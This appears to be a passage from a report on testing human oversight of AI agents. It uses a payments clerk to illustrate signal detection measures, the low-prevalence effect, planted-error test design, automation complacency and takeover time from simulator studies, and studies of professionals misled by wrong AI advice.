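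In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of AI assistance hardly changed people's overall accuracy but lowered their accuracy on questions the AI got wrong from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar problem with software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms. The software helps people find rare cancers when it is accurate but makes them miss more of them when it is wrong.

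People may score low on the AI's errors because they deferred to the AI, or because the cases it gets wrong are also the hardest ones for people. To find out which, testers need an unaided baseline on the same cases. If clerks working by hand also miss most of the agent's errors, the errors are hard to find. If they find most of them, the agent has probably made the clerks who use it less careful.

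### Separating skill from caution

A clerk's catch rate depends on caution as well as skill. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, measures the two separately. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for human oversight. They distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how well people can detect errors, from *response bias*, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They apply the method to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, once someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

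In the usual version of the theory, each payment makes the clerk more or less suspicious. Faulty payments cause more suspicion on average than correct ones, but both vary, so the two groups overlap. The theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. The clerk rejects every payment above some threshold of suspicion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Testers can calculate both from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

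d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the clerk cannot tell faulty payments from correct ones. A positive c means the clerk is reluctant to reject payments, and a negative c means the clerk rejects them readily.

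Suppose one overseer catches 70 per cent of errors with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. The z values are 0.52 and −1.28, so their difference, d′, is about 1.81 (calculated before rounding), and c is about 0.38. A second overseer catches 90 per cent of errors with a 40 per cent false-alarm rate. The z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about −0.51.

The second overseer catches more errors but is worse at telling faulty payments from correct ones. Under the model, if the second overseer rejected only 10 per cent of correct payments, they would catch 60 per cent of faulty ones, compared with the first overseer's 70 per cent. If the first overseer rejected 40 per cent of correct payments, they would catch about 94 per cent of faulty ones.

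A low d′ and a badly placed criterion need different remedies. Better training or a better screen might raise d′. A clerk with a good d′ who hardly ever rejects anything may only need to hear that the company would rather delay a payment than lose it.

The formulas fail when someone scores 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common fix, replacing a perfect score with 1 − 1/(2N) and a zero score with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. With this fix, a clerk who catches all of 20 planted errors gets 97.5 per cent (z = 1.96), and one who catches all of 10 gets 95 per cent (z = 1.64). The second clerk appears less skilled only because the test was shorter, so testers should publish the raw counts as well.

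### When most alarms are false

Which of the two overseers a company should prefer depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. Suppose they each check 10,000 payments, of which 1 per cent are faulty:

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | −0.51 |
| Faulty payments caught, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Correct payments rejected, out of 9,900 | 990 | 3,960 |
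| Share of rejected payments that are faulty | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 60.3% |

Only about 7 per cent of the payments the first overseer rejects are faulty. This overseer wrongly rejects just one correct payment in ten, but there are 99 times as many correct payments as faulty ones. In a test where half the payments were faulty, 87.5 per cent of the payments the same overseer rejected would be faulty.

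Detection software has the same problem. *Evaluating the Test Characteristics of a Prototype for AI-Assisted Radiographic Detection* tested an AI tool on more than 8,000 teeth and suggested that its alarms for some conditions were often wrong because so few teeth had those conditions.

The second overseer catches 20 more faulty payments but raises 2,970 more false alarms, or about 149 for each extra catch. If checking a rejected payment costs €10, each extra catch costs nearly €1,500. That is worth paying if a typical wrong payment loses the company €10,000, but not if it loses €200.

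A clerk in the first overseer's position will also learn from experience that about 93 of every 100 payments they reject turn out to be fine, and could reasonably start rejecting fewer.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Visual search researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where *prevalence* is the share of items that contain a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported the effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, their participants' detection rate fell from about 93 to 70 per cent when prevalence fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

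Detection may drop much further for very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. It found that detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency, so going from one in 1,000 to one in 100 helps about as much as going from one in 100 to one in ten. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The clerk may face targets this rare. If 1 per cent of payments are faulty and there are 20 kinds of fault, any one kind could turn up only once in 2,000 payments.

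Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations more cautious when targets were rare, a very large shift. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

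Evans and colleagues tested whether this happens to experts at work. They inserted 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Nine months after that part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases together in a laboratory session. The radiologists had missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers in their normal work, but only 12 per cent in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed.

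The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake. A change in caution alone does not fit the rates either. False alarms fell only from 27 per cent in the laboratory to 20 per cent in normal work, and the difference was not significant. By the formulas, the criterion rose from −0.28 to 0.16, as expected, but d′ also fell from 1.79 to 1.37. This is a crude calculation on pooled results from several people. Still, a company that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected 12 per cent of errors to get through, when 30 per cent did in normal work.

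Lapses in attention may explain part of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Habit may contribute too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "nothing here" can start to give that answer too quickly. A clerk who has clicked "approve" 200 times in a row could easily do the same.

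These results do not transfer directly to checking an AI agent's payments, partly because feedback affects them. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In one task they describe, where people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Matching an invoice to an order is arguably more like that task than like searching an X-ray. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count doubtful cases as targets.

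A payments clerk gets feedback mostly on rejections, because someone looks into every payment the clerk rejects but hardly any the clerk approves. It is not obvious whether this makes the clerk more or less likely to reject payments. At the least, testers should not reveal the right answer after each payment if nobody does so in ordinary work.

### How planting changes the clerk

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can improve the performance that testers are trying to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, 10 per cent of 250 displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays without noticeably raising false alarms. Some countries require planted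 images in airport screening, though mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

The benefit was narrow. In a second experiment, people looked for the letters T and O. When every planted display contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often.

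A company that plants only altered account numbers could therefore train its clerks to spot altered account numbers, and measure a catch rate that does not apply to duplicate invoices. Testers should plant many kinds of fault, in roughly the proportions they expect at work. They could also save one kind for the last day, to see whether clerks catch a fault they have not met earlier in the trial.

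Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which short bursts of frequent targets raised both detections and false alarms.

### How many planted errors a test needs

A clerk who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70 per cent in the test, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. The clerk could plausibly be missing more than half of all errors, or only about one in eight.

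The arithmetic is simplest for a test in which the clerk must catch everything. If the clerk's true catch rate is p and the errors are independent, meaning that the result for one does not affect the chances on the next, the probability of catching all n errors is pⁿ. The testers want a clerk whose catch rate is only 90 per cent to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

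If a clerk catches all of 29 planted errors, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the clerk's true catch rate is above 90 per cent. To claim a rate above 95 per cent, they need 59 planted errors with none missed, and for 99 per cent they need 299. If the clerk misses one, they need 46 planted errors for the 90 per cent claim and 93 for the 95 per cent claim.

Good clerks will often fail such a test. A clerk whose true catch rate is 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29 errors, and so would fail the test for "above 90 per cent" about three times out of four. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer, though it costs more. Either way, the test needs a limit on false alarms.

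### Why repeated trials on one person count for less

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but results from the same person are not. People differ in how well they find rare targets, so a clerk who catches the first few planted errors will probably catch the next one. If testers want to know how well the company's clerks do in general, they learn less from the tenth result from one clerk than from the first result from another.

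Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of planted errors per person, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's results are. It ranges from 0, where one person's results are no more alike than results from different people, to 1, where each person either catches every error or misses every error. Dividing the total number of planted errors by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent errors that would produce an equally precise estimate.

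Suppose ρ is 0.2 and six clerks each see ten planted errors. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 60 results are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. Sixty independent results could support a claim that the catch rate is above 95 per cent, but 21 are too few even for a claim of 90 per cent. With 20 clerks and six errors each, the design effect is 2, and the 120 results are equivalent to 60 independent ones.

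Planting more errors for the same six clerks hardly helps. However large m is, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is 6 / 0.2 = 30 here. That is too few to support the 95 per cent claim.

If the company wants to certify one named clerk, it needs repeated trials on that clerk that cover different days and different faults. The result then applies only to that clerk.

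Results can also cluster by case. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports 920 AI-assisted reviews, in which eight pathologists each reviewed the same 115 cases. The serious mistakes the AI induced involved only six of those cases. Similarly, showing one altered invoice to 59 clerks would produce 59 results about one invoice. If that alteration were easy to spot, the company would learn very little about whether clerks would notice others.

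The design effect is an approximation and requires a value for ρ. Testers can estimate ρ from a trial in which some clerks miss more errors than others. If no clerk misses any errors, there is no variation to estimate ρ from, so testers should choose a value from earlier trials before the test begins.

### Realistic rarity or enough data

If 1 per cent of payments are faulty, a clerk has to check 5,900 of them to encounter 59 errors, which takes about 15 working days at 400 a day. If only one payment in 1,000 is faulty, it takes 148 days. If half are faulty, the clerk needs to check only 118 payments, which takes less than a third of a day, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that the measured catch rate would then be higher than the clerk's rate in normal work, where errors are rarer.

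Spreading the work helps if the company has enough people. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, twenty clerks could each encounter six errors within a day and a half. A company with six clerks would do better to plant errors slowly over several months, as Evans and colleagues did, though the result will support a weaker claim.

A dense test is still useful for comparisons. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used a set of cases with many more cancers than normal screening. It cautions that this may have made readers more vigilant, so the rate at which they corrected errors should not be taken as an estimate for real screening. Differences between the groups are still informative, because every group read a set with an equally high share of cancers. Similarly, a payments company could use a dense test to choose between two screens, but not to claim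 that its clerks catch 90 per cent of errors at work.

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine dense tests with ordinary work. Testers measure d′ in a dense test, where they have plenty of errors. They then take the false-alarm rate from ordinary work, where almost every payment is correct and someone investigates each one the clerk rejects. If skill stays the same and only caution changes, the catch rate at work follows from

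z(catch rate at work) = d′ + z(false-alarm rate at work)

The first overseer caught 70 per cent of errors in the test, with a d′ of 1.81. If this overseer rejects only 2 per cent of correct payments at work and d′ stays the same, the catch rate there would be about 40 per cent. The z value of 2 per cent is −2.05, and adding 1.81 gives −0.24, which is the z value of about 40 per cent.

The forecast could still be too optimistic. Caruso and colleagues found no consistent effect of rarity on sensitivity, but they expect the effect to vary in both directions between studies, and in the breast screening study d′ appears to have been lower at work than in the laboratory. Testers can check the forecast by planting a small number of errors in ordinary work. If the forecast was that clerks would catch 40 per cent of errors and they catch two out of 20, the dense test differs from the job in some way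 that affects detection.

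## Simulator experiments on noticing failures and taking back control

In most tests with planted errors, the person's only job is to look for errors, but a clerk who approves payments may also have to answer suppliers' emails and chase missing delivery notes. Much of what researchers expect of overseers comes from experiments in simulators of aircraft, industrial plants and cars, where people monitor automation while doing other tasks and testers can make the automation fail whenever they choose.

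### Steady automation and divided attention

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level, and watching four meters. Participants did the first two by hand. An automatic system also monitored the meters, and when a pointer drifted off centre, it normally detected and corrected the fault. Sometimes it failed to, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press the right key. The researchers had warned everyone that the system was not completely reliable.

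Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of one group, the system caught 14 of them in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. For a second group, the number caught alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 faults per block left to find.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the other 11. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while people with the steady system continued to catch few. The steady group was no slower when it did respond and no better at the other two tasks, so it had not put its effort elsewhere. When the researchers switched the automatic system off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up.

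People whose system caught 14 faults did not differ significantly from people whose system caught nine. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that complacency came from the system's consistency, not its level of reliability, but they had so few people in each condition that they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even the better system left the participant a fault to catch every five minutes, whereas a clerk who checks 400 payments a day, 1 per cent of them faulty, sees a faulty one about every two hours.

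*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people watched meters with the help of an automated system. When they had other tasks to do as well, they became much worse at detecting the system's failures after about 20 minutes if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching the meters was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

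If clerks in a pilot study only check payments, their catch rate will probably be higher than it will be once they also have to answer a telephone, so testers should give them the rest of their normal work. Testers should also discard the first part of the trial or report it separately, because the harm took 20 minutes to appear with meters and nobody knows how long it takes with invoices.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people each had one of the three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time. The researchers built small irregularities into the automation and asked participants afterwards how many they had noticed. Participants reported 50 per cent of them in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the meter task and 25 per cent in the fuel task, which was the most complex. They did the task about as well as before when they took it back, so ten minutes of automation apparently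 isn't long enough to produce the out-of-the-loop problem.

### How much of the work to automate

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied how people resume a task when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with advice from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, until it failed. People with low situation awareness then took longer to decide. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who work out an answer understand the situation better than people who read one.

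A clerk could try both in a morning. In the first hour, the clerk works out what the company owes on each invoice before seeing the agent's figure. In the second hour, the agent shows its figure straight away. If the explanation is right, the clerk should know more about the first hour's payments, even though the screen showed the same information in both hours.

Professional pilots showed a similar pattern in Hancock's (2014) *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*. Twelve pilots flew a simulated mission in which they always did the tracking and monitoring themselves, while the computer did none, some or all of the targeting. They responded faster in the monitoring task when the computer did part of the targeting than when it did all of it, even though full automation left them with less to do.

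Results like these encouraged the idea that a medium level of automation is best because it saves effort and still keeps the person involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes this reasoning but notes that the few systematic studies had mixed results. One of them, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested several intermediate levels in a task where the situation kept changing.

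Researchers compare such studies by their *degree of automation*. Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Its degree is higher if it covers later stages or does more within a stage. Software that highlights a new bank account helps to collect information. If it also warns of possible fraud, it analyses that information. An agent that decides what to pay and queues the payment also chooses and acts, so it has a high degree of automation even though a clerk must click "approve".

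A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance while everything worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean that each increase in automation improved performance). It was also associated with worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. Researchers still rely on this result, and Johnson (2025), for example, describes it as a clear trade-off.

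### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of its 18 studies included people who were not students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compare these four with their own experiment, which varied how far a nuclear plant's procedures were automated while licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator.

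| Participants | Effect of more automation on routine performance | On performance after a failure | On situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, task outside their expertise | Worse | Not given | None found |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | None found | Not given | None found |
| Air traffic controllers | None found | None found | None found |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not given | Not given |
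| Licensed nuclear operators | None found | Not given | Better |

The nuclear operators' awareness rose substantially with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The partial eta-squared was 0.30, meaning that automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation left after allowing for other factors. A plausible reason for the rise is that automating a procedure frees a trained operator to monitor the rest of the plant, whereas a student in a laboratory has nothing else useful to monitor.

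Only the air traffic controllers have a result in the column on failures, though. "None found" is also weak evidence, because the method ranks conditions by whether they differ significantly, and a small study can miss a real difference. So the table casts doubt on the claim that automation always lowers awareness, but it provides little evidence on whether professionals take over well when highly automated equipment breaks down.

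The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the stages and levels of automation, defended them in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that changes to the trade-off model could answer some of the doubts about its use in design. After Jamieson and Skraaning published their nuclear study in full, Wickens and colleagues replied that it did not properly test the trade-off, and criticised its choice of automation and its measurement of awareness.

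Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real systems by degree of automation. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined strict levels of automation for their crews. Several airlines dropped the levels because crews combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit them. AI agents are hard to rank for the same reason. An agent that pays small invoices by itself but asks about every new supplier can be more automated than another agent in one respect and less in another.

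A company can run a pilot study without settling this dispute, but it should consider which side its own case resembles. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may predict what happens in simple tasks that students learn in a few hours. Clicking through an approval queue is such a task, but learning how 300 suppliers bill takes much longer. A newly hired clerk may therefore behave like the students, while a clerk with ten years' experience may use the time the agent saves to look into unusual cases. The two are worth testing separately.

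### The time budget

Noticing a fault is useless if the overseer cannot finish dealing with it in time. Four times have to fit within the time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

In the first example, the clerk who approved a wrong payment had 30 minutes to act, until 4:00. Noticing and understanding the mistake took 20 minutes, deciding took almost no time, and reaching the manager would have taken another 15 minutes.

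Writing the times down separately shows what the company could change. If clerks could withdraw payments themselves in one minute, the total would be 21 minutes. If the screen marked new account numbers so that the clerk noticed within five minutes, the total would be 20 minutes. The company could also send the payments at 4:30, which would double the time budget without requiring any training. The designer of a car doesn't have this last option.

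Comparing averages with the budget is a mistake, because the slow cases do the damage. Suppose the clerk needs 10 minutes to recognise a fault in 80 per cent of cases and 20 minutes in the rest. The manager answers within 5 minutes in 70 per cent of cases, 15 minutes in 20 per cent and 40 minutes in 10 per cent. The average total is 12 + 10.5 = 22.5 minutes, comfortably inside the budget of 30. But a payment gets through whenever the manager takes 40 minutes, and also when a slow clerk meets a 15-minute wait. If the two delays are independent, the share stopped in time is

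0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

So 14 per cent of the faults the clerk recognises still cause a loss. That share can rise to 20 per cent if the clerk and the manager are often slow on the same busy days. Testers should therefore run the whole sequence, including the call to the real manager, instead of timing each part on a quiet day and adding up the averages.

Some time budgets are too short for anyone to intervene. If an agent sends payments as soon as it prepares them, the clerk has only a few seconds, and no clerk will pass a test of whether they can stop a payment. The clerk is then on the loop in the National Academies' stricter sense, and the company has to add a delay or an approval step before testing the clerk.

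### Drivers taking back control

Researchers have studied how long people take to regain control most closely in driving, because some automated cars let drivers do something else until the car signals them to take over. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may need about 15 seconds to regain control, and that fully steadying the car can take 40 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds and about 1.1 kilometres in 40.

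The gap between the two figures is the difference between takeover time and takeover quality. A driver can grab the wheel within a couple of seconds and then swerve. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a review of research on drivers and automated cars, distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car, which develop at different speeds. The first movement of the wheel or pedal is therefore an incomplete measure of readiness. In the payments office, the equivalent is clicking "stop". A tester who records only this click will miss a clerk who stops the fraudulent payment but then pays the supplier twice when trying to make the payment by hand.

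In an experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), some drivers of automated cars hit an obstacle even though they had their eyes on the road and could see it. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it. Neither better visibility nor a rule that the overseer must keep watching the screen would prevent this kind of failure. A clerk makes the same mistake when he sees a new account number and assumes that the agent has already checked it with the supplier. Testers could look for this mistake by asking, after each missed error, "Whose job did you think it was to check this?"

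*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness with automation than when driving manually. This was true both of highly automated driving, which lets the driver look away from the road, and of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front but still requires the driver to attend to the road. The result fits the meter experiments, in which people monitored well until they had something else to do.

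The evidence is less settled for cars that automate only part of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings on mental workload and glances away from the road conflicted. For example, some studies had found a marked increase in these glances and others had not.

Feng discusses a newer complication, which is that cars are starting to talk to their drivers. A car approaching roadworks might ask the driver to stop watching a film and look ahead. If the driver glances up and says, "I'm ready," they may understand which lane is blocked, or they may only be cooperating. Because the car prompted the glance, it is weaker evidence than an unprompted one. The exchange also uses up some of the time budget. Conversation made drivers on a test track more engaged, but Feng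 considers it unresolved whether that improves takeovers.

AI agents in offices also ask questions. If the agent writes, "This account is new, shall I go ahead?", the clerk will probably check the account. Testers who plant errors only in payments that prompt such a question will overestimate how many errors the clerk catches. They also need to plant errors the agent doesn't ask about, because the clerk must find those alone.

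### Which skills fade

A person who takes over must still be able to do the work. Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate without use. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots in a simulator could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

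This suggests that a company could test the wrong skill. After a year with the agent, a clerk will still know how to type an invoice into the bank's website, but may no longer be able to work out from orders and delivery notes how much the company owes a supplier who bills in three instalments. A drill that only checks whether clerks can operate the manual system would not reveal this problem.

A better drill would switch the agent off for an hour and give the clerk ten invoices, including a part delivery and a disputed credit note, with no calculated totals on the screen. If the company runs this test before it introduces the agent and every six months afterwards, it can see whether accuracy falls and in which kinds of case. The simulator experiments in this section can't show whether accuracy falls over months, because most lasted a few hours and the participants had no existing skill to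 lose.

### A person supervising an AI pilot

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology analysed data from 27 people in a simulated aircraft flown by an AI pilot. Twenty-two had no flying experience, which made their position closer to that of an office worker with an AI agent. Participants sat in the cabin and classified ships off a coast while the AI pilot flew. Enemy ships could damage the aircraft if it came too close.

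Each person completed eight scenarios, combining four kinds of AI pilot with two levels of difficulty. There were 10 slow ships in the easy scenarios, and 20 ships moving three times as fast in the hard ones. The AI pilots worked as follows:

- *Waypoint*: it flew a fixed search pattern, and the person had to steer it around enemy ships.
- *Collaborative*: it treated the person's instructions as requests and could refuse them without giving a reason.
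- *Collision avoidance*: it steered around enemy ships by itself.
- *Search optimisation*: when asked, it suggested a better route, which the person could accept, reject or send back.

After each scenario, the researchers asked one question about it, such as how many ships of a certain type had appeared. People answered correctly in 79 per cent of the easy trials and 61 per cent of the hard ones. In the hard scenarios they did best with search optimisation, where they had to consider a suggestion before the AI pilot acted on it. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that involving people in decisions becomes important when the pace rises. That fits the explanation by Endsley and Kiris, but the evidence is weak, because search optimisation did not have the same advantage in the easy scenarios, and its lead over the waypoint pilot in the hard ones was not among the differences reported as significant.

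The collaborative AI pilot frustrated people most, mainly because they could not tell why it had refused. Awareness was not clearly related to mission duration or aircraft damage.

A companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, concentrates on collision avoidance. In the hard scenarios, 70.3 per cent of people passed the awareness question with the waypoint pilot and only 44.4 per cent with collision avoidance. Those are 19 and 12 people out of 27, so the two papers probably describe the same trials and should not count as two confirmations.

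The difference may partly come from the questions. In the paper's example for the waypoint pilot, people had to say how many red targets had appeared, and an answer off by one still counted as correct. In its example for collision avoidance, they had to pick the emptiest quarter of the search area. If everyone in each condition got its example question, the second question may have been harder. A pilot study should use the same pool of questions in every condition and assign them at random. One question per scenario is also very few, for the reasons that apply to any short set of probes.

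Eye tracking showed that people looked at the control screen just as much with collision avoidance as without it, so if they knew less with it, looking away was not the reason.

When many ships were close together, the software that kept the aircraft at a safe distance sometimes could not find a safe path. It gave no warning, and the AI pilot flew on into the danger zone. Participants could have set a new course at any time, but some did not, and the aircraft took damage. This was the most useful result, but nobody had planned these failures as a test, so the paper does not report how often participants caught them. The failures are still a fair example of how an agent may continue after something goes wrong without alerting anyone.

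Collision avoidance nevertheless reduced damage overall in the hard scenarios. A company can get better oversight or a safer result without getting the other. Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 5 per cent of payments and clerks catch 80 per cent of them, so 1 per cent of all payments go out wrong. A second agent makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of payments, and clerks who have grown used to its reliability catch 40 per cent of those, so 0.6 per cent go out wrong. The company is better off with the second agent, provided its remaining mistakes are no more expensive, but saying that the clerks keep it safe would be misleading.

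### What carries over to an office

People monitor worse when they have other work, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI systems because it appears with both meters and cars and does not depend on the controls of either. The case for having people make some decisions themselves is reasonable but weaker, given the dispute about professionals. The time budget calculation carries over completely because it is arithmetic.

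The takeover times measured in simulators do not carry over to office work. A driver has seconds, and the meter faults in Parasuraman's experiments lasted ten seconds. A clerk often has half an hour and can look things up or ask a colleague. The clerk can also stop everything to think, which a driver cannot do in the middle of a bend. Delaying a payment until tomorrow may annoy a supplier, but an office may be able to tolerate slow takeovers that would be fatal on a road, as long as the agent actually stops.

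A fraudulent invoice, however, is harder to spot than a drifting pointer, which looks wrong at a glance, because the invoice is designed to look right. Catch rates from simulators could therefore be too high for such faults, even though the clerk has more time. There is no sound way to convert simulator rates into rates for invoices, so a company that wants a figure for invoices has to plant errors in them and count how many its clerks catch.

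Stopping an agent can also leave more to clear up than stopping a machine. By the time the clerk intervenes, the agent may have changed the supplier's record, queued two more payments to the new account and emailed the supplier to confirm them. The clerk has to find all of this before the work is under control again. In a pilot study, testers could interrupt the agent halfway through such a task and hand the task to the clerk. They could then measure how long the clerk takes to halt the agent, and how long it is from the handover until every record is correct and the right supplier has the right amount. The second time is comparable to the 40 seconds a driver needs to steady the car, but it may be hours.

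## Experiments with professionals who receive AI advice

Many professionals who work with AI judge cases one at a time rather than monitoring a machine. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray or a teacher marks a test, and an AI system offers an answer that the professional can accept or change. This arrangement is easy to study because researchers can decide which of the AI's answers will be wrong.

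In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast images. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

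| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table has no results for radiologists working without AI advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between the columns the advice caused.

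### Nurses and an early warning system

In 2020, the engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University developed a method called Joint Activity Testing. They choose a range of difficult cases, including some that the AI handles well, some that it handles moderately well and some on which it is misleading. People judge the cases with and without the AI. The researchers report how the AI changed people's performance at each level of AI quality, whereas most evaluations would give one average.

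Their largest study had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care, with the patient's vital signs and laboratory results on the screen, and rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions:

- no AI
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
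- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports an experiment in which good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

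These percentages are changes in how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, they rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent deterioration closes it, and a 120 per cent deterioration reverses it, so that participants rate their concern 0.6 points higher for the other patients than for the emergencies.

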